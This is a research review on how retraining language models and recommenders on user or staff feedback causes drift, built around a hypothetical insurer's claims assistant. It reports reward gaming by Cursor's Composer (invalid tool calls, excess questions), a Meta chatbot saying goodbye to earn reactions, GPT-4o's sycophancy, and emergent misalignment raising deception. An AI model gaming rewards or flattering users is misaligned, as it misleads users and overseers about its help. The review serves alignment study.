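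DPO had its strongest effect when the model already leaned towards the preferred side. When the preference pairs favoured opposition to immigration, which the model rarely expressed, the model moved only part of the way towards that position. Repeated rounds could therefore favour habits the assistant already has, since each round would make them easier to strengthen in the next. Bhatia and colleagues didn't test this, because they ran each kind of training only once.

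### Side effects of training for one value

Staff who reward one quality in a model may also change several others. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) sorted existing preference data by the values that the answers expressed, such as honesty, creativity or empathy. For each of 15 values, they collected pairs in which only one answer expressed it and labelled that answer as preferred. They used DPO to train eight open models on each collection separately. The preference data came from public datasets judged by people or AI systems, so employees played no part.

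Models trained to express one value also expressed related ones, such as innovation after training for creativity and fairness after training for justice. Training for any of the 15 values made the models more empathetic and more inclined to validate the user, even when the value had no obvious link to either. A campaign to make the insurer's letters more open-minded could therefore also make the assistant more agreeable towards handlers.

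The effects on harmful requests were harder to predict. Training for empathy, honesty or respect for the law made the models decline such requests more often. Training for creativity made them decline less often, and the drop was larger than the drop from training for deception or violence. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, so an insurer that tested only the assistant's ability would probably miss these shifts.

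It is unclear how much of this came from training. In the tests of empathy, validation and harmful requests, the models also received an instruction to express the target value. For models that had already been through post-training, most of the increase came from the instruction. One Llama model expressed the target value in 2.8% of its answers at first, 4.3% after training alone, 16.2% with the instruction alone and 21.5% with both. Feedback without such an instruction might have much weaker side effects.

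### How narrow training spreads

Emergent misalignment is a more alarming side effect, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on other tasks. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained GPT-4o on insecure code and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report the newest broad test in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the problem, then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data. For most datasets, they also trained a comparison model on the same prompts with good answers.

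The score is the share of the possible worsening that occurred, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Averaged over datasets and behaviours, it ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Larger models weren't consistently safer. The two newest models had the lowest scores, but newer models may still be vulnerable. The training method reached only part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture, and Gemma-4-31B averaged 0.079 but scored 0.425 for deception. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, since its results on ordinary tests also fell by nearly seven percentage points.

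A single score can hide these changes. Researchers usually ask a model eight standard questions and count the bad answers. Models trained on insecure code gave no bad answers, even though their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. Models trained on faulty mathematics also passed, even though their deception score had risen by 0.31. An insurer that relied on one overall safety score could miss similar changes.

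The comparison models hardly changed, which suggests that ordinary, sound letters wouldn't cause this problem. Unfair refusals are more worrying because they resemble the incorrect advice that has caused emergent misalignment in other studies. But the insurer's data would probably mix them with many sound letters, and it is unclear what share of bad examples would be enough to cause misalignment.

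Researchers also disagree about the cause, which makes it hard to predict which letters would be dangerous. Domingues and colleagues describe three competing explanations: training strengthens a hidden "misaligned persona", the model learns the intent that the data implies, or the effect comes from the training process itself. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises explanations that treat models like people and argues for studying how the training data generalises.

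Training on harmless examples can still make a model less likely to decline harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two models with seven to eight billion parameters on ordinary, harmless instructions. After 100 examples, the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%.

This fairly aggressive training adjusted all the model's weights and went through the examples five times, and the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 69% to 55%. With LoRA, a method that uses less compute and trains only a small set of added weights, the model answered 2.4% of harmful requests after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same increase in data raised the rate only from 4.5% to 9.1%, so the effect varies widely between models.

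The LoRA result matters for retraining because the insurer's examples would accumulate. Fifty handlers who each close thirty claims a week would produce 5,000 letters in less than four weeks. Restarting might not help if each round trains on a larger collection, because the number of examples would still grow as it does in continual training.

This damage is easy to repair, at least in small models. Ten safety examples cut the share of harmful requests answered to zero after the 100-example run, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example run. Guo and colleagues found that the retrained model still produced an internal signal to refuse, but its final layers no longer turned it into a refusal. Safety examples had worked much less well in the booking and therapy experiments by Williams and colleagues. This may be because simulated users there kept rewarding the harmful behaviour, whereas Guo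 and colleagues' data only gave the model no practice in refusing.

### What to expect from accepted outputs and from preferences

In Roe and colleagues' supervised experiments, each model trained on everything its predecessor wrote. Training on accepted outputs is different because a handler has selected them. In Ferbach and colleagues' theory, this selection pushes the model in a way that copying alone does not. Wei and colleagues show that the push is stronger when there are more candidates to choose from, so an assistant that offers several drafts might drift faster than one that offers a single draft to accept or edit.

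The insurer's choice of which letters to keep could matter even more. Suppose 20% of the assistant's drafts on ambiguous leaks are refusals and the rest ask for an inspection. Handlers change 20% of the inspection requests into refusals and 10% of the refusals into inspection requests, and accept the other drafts. If supervised training reproduces the mix of letters exactly and the handlers' habits stay the same, the share of refusals changes as follows.

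| Round | Training on accepted drafts only | Training on accepted drafts and edited letters |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 22% | 34% |
| 5 | 31% | 59% |
| 10 | 45% | 65% |
| 20 | 72% | 67% |
| 50 | 99% | 67% |

When the assistant is retrained only on accepted drafts, handlers accept 90% of refusals but only 80% of requests in each round, so the share of refusals keeps rising. Adding the edited letters makes the share rise much faster at first, because the assistant also learns from requests that handlers turned into refusals. But the share settles at two thirds, where handlers change as many refusals into requests as requests into refusals.

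Restarting changes neither column because a model that copies the latest letters ends up with the same mix wherever it starts. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, however, copying was imperfect and traits often faded when there was little data, so the real changes could be smaller.

Preference training on the same edits would use only the letters whose drafts the handlers changed. Out of the first 100 drafts, 16 would produce a pair that favours refusal and 2 a pair that favours a request. This would push the model strongly towards refusal at first, but the push should weaken as refusals become more common, and the two kinds of pair would be equally frequent when two thirds of drafts are refusals. The push would not weaken in this way under Roe and colleagues' design, because it always treats the newest answers as the preferred ones.

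The brake could still fail if the assistant overshot two thirds. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that DPO on balanced data barely changed a model that already leaned strongly one way, so the assistant might stay there. Old pairs would also keep training the assistant towards refusal if the insurer never removed them. Restarting from the original model should limit an overshoot in preference training, provided each round is short. Restarting would do little for training on accepted outputs unless the insurer also changed which letters it kept.

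## Language models retrained on feedback in deployment

When companies describe how they retrain a deployed model, they usually want to show that it worked. Their papers and posts give precise figures for how often people accepted or liked the new outputs, but little information about what else changed. Only a few concern a company's own employees. The longest and most detailed cases rely on feedback from customers, who don't face work pressures such as pleasing a manager or closing claims. Even so, these cases involve real people reacting to a model in ordinary use, which the simulations could only imitate.

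### Support agents at Airbnb

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the published system that most resembles the insurer's. Forty customer support agents at Airbnb used it to answer messages in more than 5,000 cases. For each message, it offered two draft replies in random order. The agents recorded which draft was better and by how much, whether they would use it and why, whether the documents it was based on were relevant, and what information the system had missed.

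After the system was retrained on this feedback, the rate at which agents adopted drafts rose by 4.5%. In side-by-side comparisons, human judges preferred the retrained system's replies 60% of the time and the old system's 33%.

A separate comparison shows that the kind of feedback matters. In the table, helpfulness estimates how likely support staff are to prefer a reply. Citation correctness is the overlap between the documents the model cited and those a person cited.

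| Training data | Helpfulness | Citation correctness |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0.694 | 0.123 |
| Drafts that agents clearly preferred | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| Drafts that agents clearly preferred and also adopted | 0.718 | 0.137 |

Training on preferences alone made the replies more appealing and their citations worse. When the team kept only the preferred drafts that agents had also adopted, citations became better than the original model's, but two thirds of the gain in helpfulness disappeared. One possible reason is that agents are responsible for the drafts they send to customers, but not for the ones they merely pick in a comparison. These agents had hours to answer each message. A claims handler who is behind target might adopt whatever draft closes the claim, in which case the same filter would strengthen the bias.

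The helpfulness score isn't independent of the feedback either. It combines GPT-4's judgements with those of a smaller model that Airbnb had trained on the preferences of staff such as support agents, so it could reward a bias that the agents shared.

The notes on missing information are the most useful idea for the insurer, because they would give a handler a place to record the call to the plumber. In a test of about 2,000 cases, human and AI reviewers agreed with these notes 76.5% of the time when agents wrote them during the conversation, but only 63.9% when agents wrote them afterwards. The delay made almost no difference to agreement with the other kinds of feedback.

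Airbnb also used a language model to filter the data, which removed 34.5% of the examples before the team trained the model that writes replies. Some agents had given feedback that contradicted their own actions, such as rejecting a draft for its formatting and then sending a reply with the same formatting. Filtering improved the citations, but it meant that a language model selected which employee feedback was used for training.

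Zhao and colleagues recommend starting each round from the previous version's weights and mixing old examples with new ones. Their preference optimisation method has no reference model, so it does not directly penalise gradual movement away from the original model, although the old examples may slow that movement. The pilot was too short to show whether the model drifts in this way. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it was also too short to show how the agents' feedback habits would change.

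### Repairs at NVIDIA

*Adaptive Data Flywheel*, the NVIDIA study mentioned earlier, describes a more limited use of staff feedback. The company's internal assistant answers questions from more than 30,000 employees about subjects such as benefits, company policy and the cafeteria menu. In three months, the assistant collected 729 positive and 495 negative ratings. Staff asked about 2,000 questions a week and rated fewer than one answer in twenty, and *Adaptive Data Flywheel* acknowledges that those who gave ratings may not represent the rest.

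The engineers used the complaints to find faulty components, not to train the assistant to earn better ratings. In 26 of the 495 cases, the assistant had searched the wrong source. For example, it sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the holiday calendar instead of the company's policies. In about 3% of cases, it had misinterpreted the question while rewriting it for a search. For example, it interpreted "RESS", the real estate and site services team, as resource planning.

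The team trained small models on corrected examples of both errors. The new routing model matched the 96% accuracy of a much larger one in less than a third of the time. The new rewriting model scored 77.5%, up from 73.8%.

Under this design, employees' opinions can do little to change what the assistant favours, because there is usually a correct place to send a question about vacation days. But the design fixes only the two faults, which accounted for less than a tenth of the complaints. The rest included answers that were incomplete, unclear or wrong for other reasons.

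A few people's judgements can still have a large effect. For the rewriting model, reviewers chose four misread questions, and a language model expanded them into 5,000 synthetic examples for both training and testing. The improved score therefore shows that the new model handles variations on those four questions, but is weaker evidence of how well it will handle the questions staff ask next.

Neither company reports whether its model became more agreeable, deferred more to senior people or changed its position on disputed questions. Neither followed successive versions over many retraining rounds. Their results therefore don't rule out drift that nobody measured.

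### How workplaces shape the data

Some newer workplace systems make the model's influence on its own data easier to see. In *Trace2Policy* (2026), an AI agent audits shipping records and suggests an answer to human auditors for each case. The auditors' decisions then serve as the correct answers for improving the agent. The agent follows rules written in ordinary code, so improving it doesn't involve retraining a language model's weights. But as with accepted drafts, an auditor who sees an answer first may agree with it too readily.

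Under the plan, cases in which the agent has high confidence will skip human review as its accuracy improves. This would save time, but no one would correct the agent's confident mistakes. The accuracy figures might not reveal the problem either if they come from auditors who had already seen the agent's answers.

Managers can also distort the data before anyone rates an output. *When Less Is More* (2026) describes a company where only 14.8% of employees tried a new AI assistant in its first month. The chief executive's office then required about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target once got a warning, and those who missed it repeatedly were fined about 2% of average monthly pay. After three months, branches complained that the target took too much time, and headquarters lowered it without checking what employees had been asking the assistant.

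The study is about how the assistant was used, not about retraining, but a model trained on that company's logs would have learned partly from questions employees asked to avoid a fine. If the insurer set a similar target for accepted drafts, it would damage one of its main sources of feedback.

Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes software that Meta has begun using to record US employees' clicks, keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI agents. The recordings show how people work, not what they think of a model's outputs, so they aren't staff feedback as this report uses the term. Meta could later collect such feedback, since an internal memo predicts that agents will "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review it.

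According to heise online's *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training*, a Meta spokesperson said the company would use the data only for AI training, not for performance reviews. Employees who don't believe this may work differently because they expect a manager to see their work, which could affect the data.

### Rapid retraining at Cursor

Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, retrains much more often than Airbnb or NVIDIA. Its users are customers, though many presumably write code for an employer. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company turns acceptances and rejections of these suggestions directly into rewards.

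In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best to show no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% larger share of them.

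Suppose programmers accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model. The new model would make 79 suggestions in the same period, and they would accept about 30. Almost all the improvement comes from fewer unwanted suggestions. Programmers may well appreciate that, but the higher acceptance rate doesn't mean the model gives them more useful code. An insurance assistant with a similar reward could raise its acceptance rate by not drafting letters for difficult claims. The insurer would then receive no feedback on drafts for those claims.

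Cursor uses a related method for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In each round, Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and tests the result (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). It can release a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor compared versions in an A/B test, giving them to different groups of users at the same time. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%.

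Training also produced two cases of feedback gaming. In one, the model exploited how Cursor handled invalid tool calls. Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any example in which the call was invalid. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as bad examples.

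In the other case, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward didn't discourage the model from asking too many. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the model was making fewer edits.

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation. A simulated test records a higher score, but people trying to finish their work will notice that the model isn't helping. If the reward captures what users want, then a higher reward means a better model, and each attempt at gaming exposes a fault the company can fix.

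The argument has some force for programming, where the person who asked for bad code often sees it fail. Even there, it depends on the reward capturing what users want, and both cases of gaming arose because the reward didn't. Cursor says it discovered the excess questions through its own monitoring, not through complaints. Claims handlers are less likely to expose a problem, because an unfair refusal harms the customer, who never rates the draft.

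Frequent retraining also makes small changes between versions harder to control. With a new version every five hours, or about 1,750 a year, a refusal rate that rose by 0.01 percentage points per version would rise by more than 17 points in a year. Cursor checks each new version for significant regressions, but the post doesn't include a long-term comparison of the model's values.

The company is also exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations. Its customers' feedback would then be much closer to staff feedback, because each model would learn from people who share the same managers, deadlines and coding habits. This could help the model follow a team's conventions, but it could also teach the model the team's shortcuts, with less feedback from outsiders to counteract them.

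### When users reward a goodbye

Meta has tested how a chatbot changes when it is trained on users' heart reactions. Users of Meta AI give this "Love" reaction to about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these reactions and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of a language model that differed only in the weight given to the Love reward.

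| | No Love reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The 28% increase was from a low base, so it amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. It came with a 16% lower helpfulness score.

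The farewells appeared because people often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model therefore gave high scores to goodbyes, and the most strongly trained version sometimes ended conversations before the user had finished. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on Love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

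This fits Shapira and colleagues' theorem that training amplifies whatever correlates with high reward. The insurer's model could likewise come to ask fewer questions if handlers prefer letters that finish a claim.

The reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals too, because users tend to dislike being refused. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract these penalties. As the table shows, safety violations still rose slightly.

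Before the team trained any chatbot on it, the reward model was very good at predicting Love reactions. Across ten earlier chatbots, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions, but it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. An insurer could similarly build a model that predicts its handlers' approval almost perfectly and still learn very little about whether their decisions are right.

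### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Meta has also published a much longer record of retraining. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted to increase engagement, meaning how many people used the characters and how much. It restarted training from the same general model, Llama 3.1, for each version, but carried over data and reward models. The main reward came from trained annotators' choices between responses, and users' reactions played a smaller part.

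Of the eight versions released after the public launch, all but version 12 increased engagement. Meta's reward model rated version 12's responses higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, but in only 43.7% on internal ones. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The training had exploited errors in the reward model, and the unusually high win rate was a warning sign. Nie and colleagues now recommend keeping such win rates below 65%.

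The team measured the same characteristics in all 15 versions, which makes gradual changes visible. The share of responses with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. Unnecessary refusals in users' conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%. After emoji use jumped around versions 11 and 12, the team changed its instructions to annotators and its training data to reduce it. The share of responses with emojis was still more than three times as high in the final version as in the first.

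The drop in unnecessary refusals isn't value drift, because Meta wanted it. The more positive tone is harder to classify, because the paper presents it as an improvement but a business that needed candid advice might disagree.

Restarting didn't prevent the growth in emojis, and a further experiment suggests one reason. The researchers removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so adding them couldn't raise the score. The average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, which the researchers attribute to the model copying the style of earlier messages in the same conversation. The insurer's claim files will contain old letters that the assistant helped to write, so it could pick up its old habits from them even if the feedback were perfectly fair.

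The company had a commercial reason to keep training on conversations with its newest model. In one test, this produced 10.6% more engagement per active user than training on conversations with older versions. An organisation that mixes in older or independent data to limit drift may lose some short-term performance.

Reward models also went out of date quickly. One that Meta trained on data up to 23 September 2024 matched 60.8% of annotators' choices in the latest batch of live chats at the time, but only 50.3% in the batch from 18 October, about what chance would give for choices between two responses. Opinions about which chat is more engaging are noisy, so an insurer's reward model might stay accurate for longer. But the insurer couldn't assume that a model that predicted its handlers' choices in spring would still do so in autumn.

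Nie and colleagues decided against using thumbs-up ratings as a direct reward. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to an early clarifying question, even a good one. They also gave many ratings at the end of a conversation, when the model was thanking them or wishing them good night. The team used predicted thumbs-up ratings only to help choose training examples.

Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors working as annotators lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. These contractors were paid to annotate, but staff who give feedback alongside their main job could take the same shortcut when under pressure. A company might then train one model on another's output while believing that it had collected human feedback.

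### The GPT-4o update

Users can approve of answers that leave them worse off. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude and looked for signs that the assistant might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe signs received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. This shows why training on user ratings could be risky, though the study doesn't show that such training caused the behaviour.

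In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

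A hypothetical calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward takes 0.2 points off a flattering answer, while users' ratings add 0.5. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, flattery loses 0.06 points overall. If the split changes to 65% and 35%, flattery gains 0.045 points. This modest change in the weights makes training encourage flattery instead of discouraging it, even though neither reward has changed.

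Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. No test specifically measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and changed its launch reviews so that concerns about behaviour could stop a release.

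The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the standing instructions it gives the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a fuller account of the decision, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had tested several candidate versions. Users preferred the answers of one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to flatter people and prolong conversations, but OpenAI chose it because of the usage figures.

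The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the uneasy employees had noticed something that didn't show up in the ratings or tests.

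Staff judgement was therefore the better signal in this case, but these employees weren't giving feedback the way claims handlers do. They were experienced in designing model behaviour, they compared the model with a written description of how it should behave, and they didn't need its answers to finish other work. The insurer's closest equivalent would be a senior handler with no closure target who reviews letters against the company's policy.

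The case also shows that local incentives can affect a model without entering its training data. Daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team, and these rates favoured HH when managers chose between candidates. If the insurer tested several new assistants and always released the one that closed claims fastest, its assistant could drift towards hasty decisions even if the handlers gave sound feedback.

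Restoring the previous version, from March, didn't fully solve the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. An organisation that compares each model only with the one before it could likewise restore a version that had already drifted.

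It is still unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The employees mostly blamed giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked, but OpenAI's post lists several changes and doesn't include an experiment that removes them one at a time. The incident is strong evidence that approval ratings can fail to reveal sycophancy, but weaker evidence that they caused it. It provides little evidence about how fast the problem would grow over many rounds of retraining.

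### A habit that passed between models

A case at OpenAI shows how a model's own outputs can carry a habit from one generation of models to the next. After the company released GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality. Answers in that style made up only 2.5% of the total but contained two thirds of the mentions of "goblin".

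OpenAI had designed a reward to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company examined, this reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. As training made these words more common in answers with the Nerdy personality, they also became more common in answers without it, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI then reused some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of the data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned the creatures.

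OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never included the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees who tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed the mentions immediately, and the company added an instruction to suppress them.

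The case shows that training data can carry a habit forward in deployed models even after the original incentive has gone, as it did in Roe and colleagues' experiments. It doesn't show that staff feedback causes drift, because the original reward came from OpenAI's design, not from staff or customers.

The goblins were also unusually easy to find, because once someone had noticed them, OpenAI could count a single word across millions of answers. A hasty refusal may use the same words as a sound one, so the insurer would have to check each letter against the facts of the claim.

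## What recommender systems show

Companies have retrained recommender systems on people's reactions for much longer than they have retrained language models. A recommender chooses which posts, videos or products to show each person, usually by predicting what they will click, watch or buy. Studies of recommenders involve customers, members of the public or simulated users, never employees. But they include large randomised experiments on live platforms, which help to separate what a model shows people from what people want.

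### How an early lead grows

Suppose a shop's website shows each visitor one of two equally good kettles, and one visitor in ten clicks on the kettle they see. In the first week, the site shows both equally often, and by luck kettle A gets 55 clicks and kettle B gets 45. The recommender then retrains each week on the latest clicks. The table shows the share of visitors who then see kettle A, ignoring any further luck, under two rules for using clicks to decide how often to show each kettle.

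| Week | Exposure in proportion to clicks | Exposure in proportion to clicks squared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 60% |
| 3 | 55% | 69% |
| 4 | 55% | 83% |
| 5 | 55% | 96% |
| 6 | 55% | over 99% |

Under the first rule, the lucky lead persists but doesn't grow. Under the second, which favours the leader more than its clicks justify, kettle B almost disappears within six weeks. If the site showed only the leader, B would disappear immediately and could never get another click.

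The recommender would look accurate throughout. By week 5, 96% of clicks go to kettle A, so a test on held-back clicks would confirm that customers choose A. Dividing each kettle's clicks by the number of people who saw it would show that both still have a 10% click rate, but this check works only while the site still shows B to some visitors.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) uses the term "algorithmic confounding" for this mixing of people's preferences with the effects of earlier recommendations. The paper points out that confounding also distorts comparisons between systems, because tests on confounded data favour recommenders that resemble the one that produced the data. An insurer that tested a new assistant on letters written with the old one's help would have the same problem.

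### Simulations of repeated retraining

To measure the effect of retraining, Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users who each chose one item at every step. The users had fixed tastes, knew fairly well what they would enjoy, and were more likely to choose items near the top of their list. Some recommenders trained only once, after 50 steps, while others trained at every step after the first ten.

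The researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how much their choices overlapped. They compared this with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes, since people with similar tastes should choose some of the same things. After a single round of training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated training, it rose above the ideal level and kept rising for every recommender except one that made random suggestions. Users gained no corresponding benefit, and those who benefited least tended to overlap most with the user they were paired with.

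The comparison is imperfect because the repeatedly trained systems also started with less data collected before any recommendations were made. Still, it shows that people's behaviour can become more alike even when their tastes don't change. Handlers' letters at the insurer could likewise converge while each handler's private judgement stayed the same.

Later simulations gave less uniform results. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) starts from the real purchases of 2,191 Amazon customers and simulates two more years, retraining each recommender every month. It varies how often the simulated customers follow recommendations, from never to always.

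When customers relied more on recommendations, each person's purchases were spread more evenly over the products they bought, but purchases across all customers usually became concentrated on fewer products. One recommender, LightGCN, raised the average similarity between customers by up to 110%, while another, NeuMF, lowered it by up to 33%. The people who bought least were barely affected, perhaps because the recommenders had too little data about them.

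*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, reinterpreted the first finding. It added listening records from the music service Last.fm and tracked diversity month by month instead of comparing only the end points. Individual diversity fell over time regardless of how often people followed recommendations. People who relied on recommendations more had started out more diverse, so they could still look more diverse at the end.

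The researchers attribute the decline to the feedback loop. But they also tested a setting in which nobody followed recommendations, so the recommender can't be the whole explanation. The simulated users strongly favored popular items and things they had bought or played before, which could narrow their habits even without recommendations.

Both papers are relevant to how an organisation measures drift. If the insurer compared two offices at the end of a year, the one that used the assistant more might have more varied letters, even though variety had fallen in both. To tell how much of the fall came from retraining, the insurer would need measurements from several dates and from an office without the assistant.

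### What people click and what they say they want

Simulations have to assume how people react to recommendations, while researchers who audit real platforms can observe those reactions. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) reports a February 2023 study of 806 Twitter users. Twitter ranked posts by predicted engagement, such as replies, reposts and time spent looking. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets from this ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order.

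The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers varied in the chronological feed.

| Participants' answers | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
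| Reader's feeling towards the other side | −0.17 |
| Wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Wants to see political tweets like this | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the tweets in Twitter's ranked feed overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, so more time spent wasn't good evidence that people wanted what they saw.

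Asking people what they want can preserve their biases. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets according to participants' answers, the feed became less angry and hostile, but almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Similarly, if the insurer replaced quick acceptances with careful ratings, it might get fewer hasty letters but keep any bias that handlers hold on reflection, such as a belief that most leak claims are exaggerated.

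*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, with their broader values. The participants completed a survey about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and a language model judged which values the posts in their feeds expressed (Petrova, 2026, *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*). The accounts people followed generally matched their values, but the posts that the algorithm promoted tended to conflict with them.

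The researchers then recorded participants' activity on X for a day. Likes and reposts generally went to posts that matched a person's values, but the match was weaker for replies, and Democrats' replies went slightly more often to posts that conflicted with their values. X's algorithm weights replies heavily, so the researchers suggest that arguing with a post may bring people more posts like it. They didn't follow the feeds through later updates to see whether this happens.

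The kind of reaction a company counts can matter as much as the number of reactions. If an insurer treated time spent on a draft as a sign of interest, it would reward drafts that handlers had to struggle with. Handlers' edits are more informative than replies to posts on X, provided the training method uses the edited text and doesn't just record that the handler engaged with the draft.

### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

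A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms shows how a small change in exposure can affect later recommendations. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a week-long campaign from 2022, in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the platform made these videos more likely to appear between 1 and 5 a.m., until the user had received one.

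The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, against 2% of the second. During the campaign, the first group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the second's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities. Because it rarely showed these users celebrity videos, it had little evidence to correct the mistake. The reminders supplied that evidence, and the recommender changed what it showed next. The feeds shifted towards subjects that people interested in celebrities had already tended to watch, which supports this account. The use of live streams, which a separate system handled, didn't change.

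This is plausible, but the researchers couldn't inspect how the recommender represented each user. In the weeks after the campaign, celebrity entertainment's share of people's feeds rose by only 0.6% of its usual level, while that of games rose by 3.9%. In almost every category, users also became more likely to watch what the feed offered. Better recommendations could explain this, but users may instead have come to like the app more overall, which the researchers couldn't fully rule out.

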